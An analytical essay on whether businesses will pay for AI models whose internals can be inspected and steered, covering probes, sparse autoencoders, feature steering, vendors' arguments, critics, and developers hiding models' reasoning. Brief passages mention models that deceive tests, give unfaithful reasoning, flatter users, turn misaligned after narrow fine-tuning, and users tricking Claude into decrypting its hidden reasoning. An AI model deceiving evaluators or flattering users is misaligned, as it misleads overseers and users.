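# Commercial demand for AI models that can be inspected and steered

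## What a buyer can inspect or change in an AI model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training on enormous amounts of text. Engineers don't choose these numbers, and looking at them gives little idea of why the model answers as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Interpretability research aims to close this gap.

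A few companies now sell tools that came out of this research, but it is unclear how many businesses want them. Two properties matter to a prospective customer. Legibility is how well people can understand, from a model's internals or its written reasoning, why it does what it does. Intervenability is how far someone can change a model's behaviour by acting on its internals, rather than by rewording the prompt or retraining. Behavioural control is broader and includes any way of shaping what a model does, so a company can have a good deal of it even when nobody can tell why the model behaves as it does.

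For example, a bank might run a customer-service assistant that answers questions about fees, cards and mortgages. The assistant can also call tools, which are outside programs that look up an account, refund a charge or open a complaint. The bank could spend money on prompts and fine-tuning, checks of the assistant's output, an audit trail, probes that read the model's activations, or ways to steer the model by changing its internal computations.

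### Changing and checking the text

The cheapest way to change the assistant is to reword its prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each customer's message. The bank might add an instruction never to recommend an investment. The bank or the developer can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on examples of good answers, which changes the weights. Prompting requires only a text interface, while fine-tuning requires either the weights or a developer that offers it as a service.

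Neither method explains why the model behaves as it does. If the new prompt works, the bank knows that the answers improved on the cases it tried, but not what changed inside the model or whether an unusual customer will bring the old behaviour back. Still, only training can do some jobs. Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, are enthusiastic about acting on internals directly, but they concede in *Beyond the Black Box* that a model needs fine-tuning to take in new knowledge.

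The bank can also check the text. A filter is a program that scans messages on their way in or out and blocks some of them, for instance those that contain the pattern of a card number. An LLM-as-judge check uses a second language model at the same point to read and grade what the first one wrote. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls this a "text monitor". *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) points out that text checks work with any model, including one that the bank can reach only through an interface. However, they can use only the text. A judge can catch the assistant promising that a fund cannot lose money, but it has much more difficulty telling a lucky guess from a known fact when the two sentences look alike.

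### What a record contains

Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly refunds a £200 charge. An audit trail, which is a stored record of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and approvals, lets the bank's investigators see what the customer wrote, what the account lookup returned, when the refund went through, and which employee, if any, approved it. To keep an audit trail, the bank mostly needs to store data that already passes through its own systems.

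A record of what an AI agent did may be most of what the law requires. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, under the European Union's data protection and AI rules, a company whose agent acts in several steps will probably comply by showing the agent's inputs, its tool calls, who approved what, and the results. Offering the model's written reasoning as an explanation is likely to count for less.

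A complete record of the refund would show that the lookup came first, but not why the model issued the refund. The cause could have been the account history, the customer's anger, or a phrase in the message that resembled an instruction. Investigators could rerun the conversation without the angry words and see whether the model still issues the refund. This experiment is useful and needs no access to the model's internals, but it produces new evidence about behaviour that the original record does not contain. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the bank can store that as well. That reasoning is more text from the same model, and it may or may not match the computation that produced the refund.

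### Activations, features and probes

To get closer to the cause, the bank has to look at what the model computes. As the assistant processes a message, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model computes new activations for each input, using weights that stay fixed after training. Anthropic's researchers call these lists "opaque to a human reader" in Transformer Circuits Thread.

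A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. To find features, engineers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features. Training penalizes both the error in rebuilding the original activations from that list and the total strength of the features on it. The second penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token.

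Suppose a layer of the assistant's model has three activations instead of thousands, and on the word "charge" they are (2, 1, 1). The bank has an SAE with six features. One tends to be active in text about fees and has the pattern (1, 0, 1). Another tends to be active in complaints and has the pattern (0, 1, −1). Twice the fees pattern plus once the complaints pattern gives exactly (2, 1, 1), so the SAE replaces three hard-to-interpret numbers with "fees 2, complaints 1" and leaves its other four features at zero.

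A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind needs no list of features. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. If a complaint probe has the weights 0, 1.5 and −0.5, its score for this token is 0 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, which the standard logistic formula turns into a probability of about 73%. The bank could send every message with a probability above 50% to a human.

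Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that the interpretability company built to find personal data in messages to the Japanese technology firm's AI agents. The underlying model computes 4,096 activations per token at the layer used, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts these into 32,768 possible features. Another language model usually labels the features later by reading the passages where each one is most active and writing a short description.

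A probe can warn the bank before the model acts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a follow-up to their earlier work, Tatsat and Shater (2026) complain that logs arrive only afterward. They trained one probe to estimate whether the next step calls for a tool and another to estimate how risky the next tool call is, so that a monitor could hold a dubious refund for approval. By their own rating, probes on raw activations predict best, while probes on SAE features predict slightly less well but give an auditor named features to examine. They rate logs low for audit purposes, which seems to conflict with the view that compliance depends on records. The rating makes more sense if they have diagnosis in mind, because it is hard to find out why a model did something from a log, even though logs are very good for establishing what happened.

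A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that this information caused the model's action. For example, a probe can detect anger in a message, but the model might have ignored that information when it issued a refund. Tatsat and Shater set highly ranked features to zero and reran the probe to learn which features its prediction depended on. They note that this is evidence about the probe and does not establish what causes the model's tool calls.

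Companies serve models to many users at once with programs such as vLLM. According to Khatri, who wrote an open-source library for running probes inside such programs, their ordinary extension points give access only to the model's final scores for the next token, not to the earlier activations that a probe reads. Anyone who wants to run a probe on live traffic therefore needs control of the serving software.

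In Goodfire's work for Rakuten, probes read the activations of a "sidecar", a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) that processes the same messages as the main model. A bank that can't read the activations of its closed assistant could use the same setup to detect personal data in customers' messages. But the sidecar's activations would give the bank no direct evidence of why the assistant refunded a charge.

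### Steering, and models built to be steered

Feature steering means raising or lowering a feature's strength while the model runs, to change its output. In the invented example, raising the complaint feature by 2 means adding 2 × (0, 1, −1) to the activations, which changes them from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 3, −1). The model then uses the new activations in the rest of its computation. The bank hopes the reply will treat the message as a complaint.

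Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes a commercial service that let customers inspect and steer Llama 3.3 70B. They could search for the model's features by meaning, turn them up or down, list the ones active in a conversation, and make the model stop writing when a feature passed a chosen strength. Goodfire has since deprecated the service, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

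A feature is named for the texts that activate it, so its name doesn't reliably predict what steering it will do. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found that turning up Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for gender bias awareness also raised the model's score for age bias. A bank that steered its assistant would have to test each setting much as it tests a new prompt.

Alternatively, the bank could buy a model that is interpretable by design, meaning one built and trained so that its predictions pass through named concepts. Guide Labs sells access to one by invitation. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes its chat window, where a panel lists the concepts behind each chunk of an answer, another view finds similar chunks in the training data, and a button amplifies or suppresses a concept. The bank could inspect and steer this model without negotiating for the weights,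 but it would have to give up the model it already uses. The passages in the training-data view resemble the answer but may not have caused it.

### Who has access to what

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access for auditors, which also apply to customers. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and study outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements in between. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer made and deployed the system, such as its training data and internal test results.

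A buyer of a closed model has roughly black-box access, because the developer keeps the weights and returns only text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that black-box tests are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, and that behaviour is what a bank's customers experience. But the buyer depends on the developer even for basic facts, such as which model answered a request. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would make visible certain safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. These safeguards passed some requests about building AI to a less capable model. If a developer makes such a switch silently, the "model version" line in a buyer's audit trail may be wrong.

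Developers can choose to give outsiders limited access to a model's internals. Anthropic, for example, has invited outsiders to apply to try an interface for steering a subset of Claude's features. According to the sign-up form, the interface is for experiments, not production use.

These differences in access separate four kinds of buyer:

- **Enterprises using closed models.** They can buy prompts, text checks and audit trails freely, and fine-tuning where the developer offers it. Reading or steering the model itself requires the developer's help.
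- **Firms running open-weight models.** Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a firm that runs one on its own machines can use every method described above, provided it has engineers who know how. The Barclays analysts ran their experiments on models of this type.
- **Inference hosts.** These companies run models on their own computers for other firms. They control the serving software, so one host could attach probes to the traffic of many customers. A bank that rents an open-weight model from a host needs that host's cooperation.
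- **Model developers.** Firms that train models have full access to them. Those that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concerns probes for Google's own models, and it gives a reason that has little to do with curiosity about the internals: a probe reuses computation that the model has already done, which is cheaper than having another language model process the full output.

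This market is harder to measure when developers build their own probes, because they spend money on salaries and computing time but no sale takes place.

### From a purchase to an architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections through which information flows. Customers' money could influence which architectures succeed, but only if four things are true:

1. Buyers value access to a model's internals, over and above good behaviour and good records.
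2. They pay for that access, through higher prices or by taking their business to whoever provides it.
3. There are enough of them, spending enough, to matter to the companies that develop models.
4. What they want requires a different architecture, and a tool added to an ordinary model will not do.

The fourth condition matters because developers would have no reason to build models differently if a bank's probes worked on the models they already make, even if the bank paid well for the probes and many other buyers followed. Research on image classifiers suggests that this is a real concern. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) defined "intervenability" more narrowly, as the average fall in a model's prediction error when someone edits the concepts it works with, for example by marking a fracture on a chest X-ray. They then fine-tuned ordinary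 networks to respond better to such edits, without changing their architecture. On chest X-rays, those networks responded better than models built around named concepts from the start.

There are three main views about commercial demand for models that can be inspected and steered. One is that businesses will come to favour these models and buy from the developers who build them. Another is that businesses want good results and dependable records, and will not pay extra for internals they can read. The third is that AI developers and hosting companies are the main customers for inspection and steering tools, since they have the access and the engineers to use them.

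## The case that buyers will reward models they can inspect and steer

When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can usually trace the failure to particular lines of code and change them. Nobody can do this with a large language model. People who expect buyers to favour models they can inspect and steer think that once businesses depend on AI for important work, they will want to repair it as they repair their other software.

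### The software argument

Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, made this case to engineers in a November 2024 essay on feature steering. Ho wrote that today's models "cannot be edited or debugged in any meaningful way", which makes for "a terrible way to build software". Software becomes reliable only after it ships, as customers run into bugs and engineers fix them, so a system that engineers can't fix stays unreliable.

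Ho thinks the usual remedies fall short. An engineer who keeps rewording a prompt soon gains little from each attempt and tends to break something that used to work. Fine-tuning takes time, money and carefully chosen examples, and the model may learn the wrong lesson from them. For instance, if a bank's example answers all happen to be short, its assistant may learn to be brief even with a customer who needs a full explanation of a mortgage. Ho proposes steering instead. Writing a prompt is an indirect way to activate certain features inside the model, while steering sets those features directly.

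Some of the uses in Goodfire's essay are easy to imagine in a business. A company with ten kinds of customer could use one prompt for all of them and adjust the model's features for conciseness and technical detail to suit each group. A customer-service agent could offer a bigger discount when the model detects that the customer is angry. Ho also argues that prompts often force a binary choice, such as concise or not concise, whereas an engineer can turn a feature up by any amount. This overstates the difference, because a prompt can also specify a degree, for example by asking for eighty words.

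Ho reported that teams that spoke to Goodfire preferred rewording prompts and moving quickly to newer models over putting resources into fine-tuning. Ho saw an opening for steering, because changing a feature is as quick as testing a new prompt. But features are specific to one model, so a team that switches models can keep its prompts and adjust them but has to find and test its features again. Customers who like to switch may not want to invest much in steering either.

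In 2025 Ho restated the argument in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, this time using a real failure as the example. That April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Ho thinks better debugging tools might have let OpenAI turn the testers' impression into a specific finding. Goodfire wants AI models to have equivalents of the tools programmers already use, such as stack traces, which list the steps a program was carrying out when it failed, and "diffs", which show what changed between two versions of a file.

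By February 2026, Goodfire was also talking about training. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, wants engineers to correct a model while it learns. He compared training a model today to driving a bus using a fogged-up rear-view mirror and touching the wheel once every few hours. Such corrections would help a firm that trains models, but a bank that rents a finished assistant has no training run to correct.

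### Lenders, hospitals and laboratories

Guide Labs, which builds models that are interpretable by design, has in mind a more specific customer, the professional who must answer for a decision. When it announced its seed funding in 2024, the company gave three examples: a doctor who wants to know why a model suggested a diagnosis, a loan officer who wants to check whether a model relied on an applicant's gender or race, and a biologist who wants to know why a model proposed a certain protein sequence and to adjust the protein's properties. The founders had already written in *Guide Labs* (2024), a launch notice on the site of their backer, the startup accelerator Y Combinator, that "it is not enough to only provide an answer" in medicine, lending and drug discovery.

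In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), the company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, argued that a model can be very capable without being reliable. One of his examples is a model that researchers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect directions, but when the researchers reconstructed its internal map of the city, they found streets at impossible angles and flyovers crossing other roads. A customer who looked only at the directions would not have known about these errors.

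Guide Labs' remedy is to let users trace outputs and suppress concepts, as they can in Clarity. A loan officer who found that a concept for gender had contributed to a refusal could switch it off and run the application again. This would be a useful test, but it wouldn't guarantee a fair decision, because an applicant's first name or job history can carry much of the same information.

Adebayo is as critical of tools like Goodfire's as of prompting. Adebayo calls looking for features in a model after training "reading tea leaves", because nothing in the training made the model organise its knowledge in a way people can follow. In experiments Adebayo cites, random versions of SAEs scored as well as fully trained ones on tests of interpretability. SAEs trained from different random starting points also produce different sets of features.

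The two companies therefore agree that customers will want models they can inspect and steer, but disagree about what those customers should buy. If Goodfire is right, developers can keep building ordinary models and add tools to them. Goodfire has hedged a little by inviting a few organisations, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, to work with it on custom interpretable models. Still, the commercial case for a different architecture rests mostly on Guide Labs' version of the argument.

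### Explanations as a commercial advantage

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known person to link interpretability with sales. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* is mostly about safety and gives the commercial point two sentences. After urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, he added as an incentive that Anthropic would seek "a unique advantage" by using interpretability commercially, especially in industries that prize "an explanation for decisions". He said competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more too.

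Amodei was stating an intention, partly to goad rivals. He did not write that Anthropic already had the advantage, and he named no customer, product or price. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he cited Anthropic's early interpretability research as a sign of the company's commitment to its principles and said, with a hedge, that the work had no commercial value. The essay describes a plan to make money from research that Anthropic did not begin for that purpose.

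Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei gives two reasons why opacity costs AI developers business. First, companies avoid AI in many "high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings" because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Second, opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

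A bank that wants fewer errors might accept any method that reduces them, including better testing. A bank that wants an explanation for a mortgage decision seems more likely to need access to the model's internals, but it could instead let a simple scoring formula make the decision and use the language model only for the paperwork.

### What the investors said

Goodfire's investors, who profit if buyers come to agree, gave similar reasons for funding it. Lightspeed's *Goodfire* (2024) uses the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term "Software 2.0" for programs whose behaviour comes from trained parameters instead of handwritten code. Engineers can change a single line of ordinary code, but a single new training example may affect a whole model. Lightspeed expected Goodfire to supply the missing tools for exploring a model and editing it precisely. It also expected governments to demand explainable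 AI, after which "enterprises will need to provide clear rationales for model behavior".

In *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, asked whether readers would be happy on a plane without knowing how its autopilot behaves. Most passengers don't know, but they are reassured that the autopilot's engineers do. Das joined Goodfire's board, Menlo runs a fund jointly with Anthropic, and Anthropic invested in the same round, so Ho, Das and Amodei are not independent sources. Amodei's stated reason for investing was the responsible development of powerful AI, while Das spoke of customers, telling Goodfire that it would help enterprises "truly understand, guide, and control their AI systems".

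Yan-David Erlich of B Capital had more direct experience of buyers, having been chief operating officer and chief revenue officer of Weights & Biases, whose software helps engineers track machine-learning experiments. In Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026), Erlich recalled thousands of teams that could monitor their models but "couldn't truly understand why their models behaved the way they did". The frustration was common, but those teams went on building models with tracking software alone, and Erlich did not indicate how much more they would have paid to understand them.

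### The argument in steps

The strongest version of the case combines the engineers' argument with the professionals':

1. Businesses will pay for AI that is reliable enough for work where mistakes are costly.
2. A complex system becomes that reliable only if someone can find the cause of a failure and correct it without causing new ones.
3. Nobody can do this for a large model with only prompts, fine-tuning and tests of its behaviour.
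4. People who have access to the model's internals can do it, or soon will.
5. In some industries, buyers must also explain individual decisions, and an explanation is trustworthy only if it comes from the model's internals.
6. Therefore, buyers will pay more for models they can inspect and steer, or will move to developers who offer them.

Guide Labs would add that only a model built to be readable gives dependable access to its internals, and would conclude that readable architectures will become more widely used.

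Hardly anyone disputes that buyers want reliability. But surveys of executives who complain about AI errors can't show whether reliability requires access to a model's internals, because that is an engineering question. A customer can want a model to stop making mistakes without asking to edit it, yet advocates tend to treat these as the same demand. For example, Goodfire says its partners and customers want to "reliably design, edit, and debug models" before they trust them with important work.

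ChatGPT's period of flattering users counts against the claim that engineers need access to a model's internals. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) pointed out that people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by improving the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's activations at any stage. Potts is a Stanford researcher who works on interpretability and defends it, so his concession is more convincing.

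Potts nevertheless expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and more people try to defeat them. For that reason, if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, while relying on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. Amodei adds a reason to distrust tests for deception. A deceptive model may give reassuring answers, so questioning it is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

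So the claim about internals is most plausible for failures that are rare, hidden or provoked by an attacker, which makes the market smaller. A bank that worries about wrongly refunded fees can check a few thousand conversations and count the errors. It needs more than that only if it worries about what its assistant might do in situations no one has thought to test.

### Software and employees that nobody can inspect

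One objection is that businesses already depend on things they can't inspect. A bank relies on testing, supervision and contracts to manage payment systems whose code it has never seen and thousands of employees whose brains it can't examine. Roelof Botha, an investor at Sequoia Capital, raised a similar objection with Ho on the firm's podcast, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, saying that people made good use of medicines and simple engines without understanding the chemistry or physics behind them.

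For software, the best reply is that the supplier can inspect it. A bank can't read the code of its payment system, but when it reports a fault, the supplier's engineers can look for the line responsible. Amodei notes that ordinary software does something because a human programmed it to, whereas a model's developers can't say precisely why it chose one word over another. So when the bank reports a strange answer from its AI assistant, no one can look up the cause.

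Employees are different because people have long experience of how other people go wrong. A manager can guess that someone who cheats on expenses might also mistreat a client's money. Ho told Sequoia Capital that models are "really alien cognition", and cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on insecure computer code. The model then began to praise Hitler and say it wanted to enslave humanity. No manager would expect this of a programmer who wrote insecure code. A company can also limit the damage one bad employee does, while a fault in a model may appear in every conversation the company has.

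I think these replies show that AI is harder to trust than a payment system or a bank clerk, but not that the customer should be the one to inspect it. With ordinary software, the supplier reads the code and the bank pays for a system that works. Ho's answer to Botha has a similar limit. Ho said that early steam engines sometimes blew up, and that they became safer and better once engineers had thermodynamics. But Ho also granted that the steam engine had already started the Industrial Revolution by then, so plenty of buyers didn't wait for the theory. In the same conversation, Ho admitted that Goodfire had not yet worked out how to make precise edits without unintended side effects, and the argument depends on those edits.

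### What the view predicts

Some advocates say that demand already exists, and others forecast it. Guide Labs wrote in 2024 that demand for models that people can debug, steer and understand "is ever increasing", though it gave no figures. Lightspeed was writing about the "not-too-distant future", Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, and Ho told Sequoia Capital that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028. Weak sales in 2026 would therefore count much more strongly against Guide Labs' claim than against the forecasts.

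The most basic prediction is that customers will buy tools for inspecting and steering models and keep paying for them. Free demonstrations are weak evidence of this, and so are invitation-only previews, such as the one Plant and Guo announced for Guide Labs' Clarity. Interest in buying the toolmakers is weak evidence too. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, but a developer's interest in a research company is little indication of what banks would pay for a readable model.

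A price premium would be much stronger evidence. The clearest case would be a buyer who pays more for a model it can inspect when an opaque model of equal quality is available. A buyer who accepts a somewhat weaker model in order to inspect it would be similar evidence, because it gives up quality instead of money.

If hospitals and lenders need access to a model's internals, they will probably start asking for it in their purchasing contracts, for example through the right to run probes or see which concepts contributed to a decision. If they instead ask for logs, test results and notice of model changes, that would suggest they care about behaviour and records.

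If Guide Labs is right, readable architectures should take a growing share of use, probably starting in lending, medicine and drug discovery. Goodfire's view doesn't depend on this shift. On the Latent Space podcast, its staff discussed lightweight probes that add almost no delay and can work in regulated industries. If customers bought many of these probes but kept using ordinary models, Goodfire would have been right about demand even though Guide Labs was wrong to expect a move to readable architectures.

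## The case that buyers want good results and records, not readable internals

One view is that a business with an unreliable model wants the errors to stop, and wants someone else to pay for any that remain. It can try to get both without knowing anything about the model's activations. Goodfire and Guide Labs both assume instead that the business will want to know what is wrong inside the model.

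A bank that wants to stop its assistant from wrongly refunding charges can test it on old conversations before launch. Its contract can set a maximum error rate and require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. A warranty can make the supplier pay when errors exceed the maximum, and an insurer can cover losses that the warranty leaves out. An employee can approve every refund above £100, and the bank can use logs to establish what happened when a customer complains.

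A warranty also moves the problem to the company best placed to solve it. If errors cost the developer money, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, which might be a probe, more training data or a second model that checks the answers. The bank has no reason to care which method the developer uses. On this view, customers pay for interpretability only when it is the cheapest fix, and even then the developer chooses it. The argument is weaker for small customers, who are unlikely to have the bargaining power to get a frontier developer to sign such a warranty.

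### Replacing a model instead of repairing it

Developers release new models so often that a customer with a faulty one can sometimes wait for the next one. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the settings that control Claude's reasoning, covers nineteen models, including six versions of Opus.

Whether it is cheaper to wait for a better model depends on how much the fault costs in the meantime. Suppose the bank's assistant makes 40 wrong refunds a month of £200 each, a total of £8,000. Engineers could find and correct the cause inside the model for £50,000. A better model is due in three months, and moving to it would cost £20,000 in testing and rewritten prompts. With £24,000 in wrong refunds before then, replacement would cost £44,000 in total. That is less than the repair, and the bank might have moved anyway to get a lower price. If the next model were a year away, the refunds alone would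 cost £96,000 and the repair would be worth making.

Many companies already switch language models. In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, 55% had done so at least once, mainly to cut costs, and 93% agreed that different models suit different jobs and that this calls for continual evaluation and switching. The survey was done for Dataiku, which sells software for managing models from several providers and so gains when customers switch. Dataiku advises firms to keep logging and usage controls outside the model, so that the records survive a change of provider. A firm that follows this advice treats its model as replaceable and has little reason to pay for a close study of one it may soon drop.

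But replacing a model is riskier than repairing it, because the new model may have the same fault or a new one. ChatGPT's period of flattering its users, for example, began with an update. Dataiku also concedes that switching often takes significant rework, because companies have built their prompts and data pipelines around one model.

### What the critics of interpretability argue

Critics have made parts of this case, though usually about safety research rather than sales. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that more than a decade of trying to explain models neuron by neuron has had "roughly nonexistent" returns. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so his criticism is unlikely to come from indifference to what models might do.

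Critics of interpretability mainly argue that frontier models are too large to explain briefly. A model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of more than a billion to one. If so short an explanation captured the model, engineers could presumably have built something far simpler. The explanation leaves out the long tail of odd cases, where the risks tend to be. This is a problem for advocates of interpretability, whose best argument was that access to internals would catch rare failures.

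The argument is stronger against explanations of a whole model than against explanations of one decision. A bank that wants to know whether an angry phrase triggered a refund doesn't need an explanation of the rest of the model. But even narrow explanations can be slow to produce. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying the components behind a single task. The components performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. A customer that changes models every few months could easily receive such an explanation after it had stopped using the model.

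Besides checking outputs, the two favour representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns spread across many neurons. Hendrycks has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Both doubt that people will be able to read models in detail, but they are optimistic about changing them from the inside.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote that he had never seen anyone in industry use GradCam, a well-known tool that highlights the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. He said such tools seemed useful, but "accuracy remains the king". He admitted that these remarks were based on feeling. They also predate most commercial use of language models, so they are weak evidence about customers today.

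### Reasoning that customers pay for and cannot read

The best evidence for this view is that developers withhold the reasoning many models write out before they answer, and customers still buy those models. Reading this reasoning would be the easiest way to inspect a model, because a customer would need no weights, probes or specialist engineers to do it.

OpenAI started the practice of hiding a model's reasoning from customers in September 2024 with its o1 models. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's reasons, which included user experience and "competitive advantage". OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its users. The model had to write freely for this to work, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show customers the result. Willison,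 a software developer, objected that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me" and called the decision a big step backwards.

Two of OpenAI's rivals showed their models' raw reasoning for a while. Anthropic made it visible in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gave trust as the first reason, since people who can watch the model reason can check its answers more easily. Google showed raw reasoning in AI Studio, its website for developers, although it had already removed the text from its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* called this visibility a key advantage of Gemini 2.5 Pro over OpenAI's models.

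Both companies gave up that advantage in May 2025. Google replaced the raw text in AI Studio with summaries. Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4, at first only for the longest 5% or so of reasoning. It told Axios that it wanted to "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models" (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025).

Google's customers complained when it removed the raw text of its models' reasoning from AI Studio. The user who opened *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, had relied on that text to debug prompts and see how the model reached a result. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in the thread that "the value is clear" and that Google could explore bringing the raw text back to AI Studio. He defended the change in the consumer app, where very few people read the reasoning.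 According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, in mid-2026 the API still returned only an encrypted version of the reasoning and an optional summary.

Other developers had similar policies in 2026:

- OpenAI did not expose the raw reasoning of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers could request a summary, but some had to verify their organisation first.
- xAI encrypts the reasoning of its Grok models, as xAI's *Model Capabilities* explains. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, adds that customers can read only a summary.
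- Anthropic has no setting that returns Claude's raw reasoning. On its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even the summary is off unless the customer turns it on. A customer who asks the model to write its reasoning into the answer instead may get a refusal.

Customers still pay for the reasoning they can't see. In a sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 billed output tokens, or about 86%, are hidden reasoning. That is one example rather than an average, but OpenAI warns that a hard problem can use tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

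Anthropic has been the most explicit about the risk of copying. A rival can train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, and written reasoning is especially useful for this. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how some users got around the encryption by editing the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude decrypted its own reasoning and printed it. Anthropic now checks whether anyone has altered the conversation, and on Claude Fable 5.2 the check applies to every API account. Anthropic also warns that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

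Some large customers may have obtained more than summaries. When Anthropic introduced summaries in *Claude 4*, it invited users who needed the raw text to ask its sales team about a "Developer Mode". Its later guide, *Extended thinking*, offered this only "in rare cases", and AWS's *Extended thinking* referred Amazon's cloud customers to their account team. Neither company published a price, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone got access. Anthropic's current guide does not repeat the offer where it explains summaries, although private arrangements may still exist.

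### What the customers' acceptance shows

Anthropic and Google dropped a feature that their main rival lacked and that they knew some customers valued. If many large customers had threatened to leave, the companies would probably have reversed the decision by now, but Anthropic has become stricter. If customers won't leave over text that anyone can read, it seems unlikely that many would leave over activations, which take a specialist to interpret.

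However, developers' choice to withhold raw reasoning doesn't show that it is worthless to customers. Suppose customers would pay 5% more to see it, but the developer expects to lose 10% of its revenue to copying if it shows it. The developer would be right to withhold it. Outsiders can infer only that the developer expected to lose more from copying than customers would pay for the text.

Customers may also have doubted the value of seeing raw reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of it, and that DeepSeek R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. When Anthropic first showed Claude's reasoning, it warned that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention. A sensible customer might therefore not mind losing this record but still want a more reliable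 one. Future models may not reason in readable text at all.

### Where results and records fall short

Tests can measure how often common failures happen, but they are poor at ruling out rare ones. Suppose a bank tests its assistant on 3,000 conversations and finds no serious failures. The true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a test of this size would find no failures about 5% of the time. If the assistant handled a million conversations a month, about a thousand of them would fail. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the bank would need three million test conversations with no serious failures, and they would have to resemble what real customers and attackers will type.

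The bank can tolerate this if each failure is a £200 refund and an employee approves the large ones. The problem is more serious if a failure reveals another customer's account, or if someone finds a phrase that triggers the fault every time. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but one fault in a model can affect every customer in the same week. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and a three-month-old model has hardly any. The case for results and records therefore contains a tension, because replacing models quickly makes repair look wasteful but also keeps erasing the track record that tests, warranties and insurance depend on.

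Long tasks cause a different problem. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and never notices its own mistakes, will complete a 200-step job without error only about 37% of the time. The log would list every step, but the failure might come from a wrong assumption at step 12 that made the next 188 look sensible. One developer told Google that raw reasoning had "helped enormously in tuning agentic workflows correctly". Kilpatrick could imagine raw reasoning becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more while they reason.

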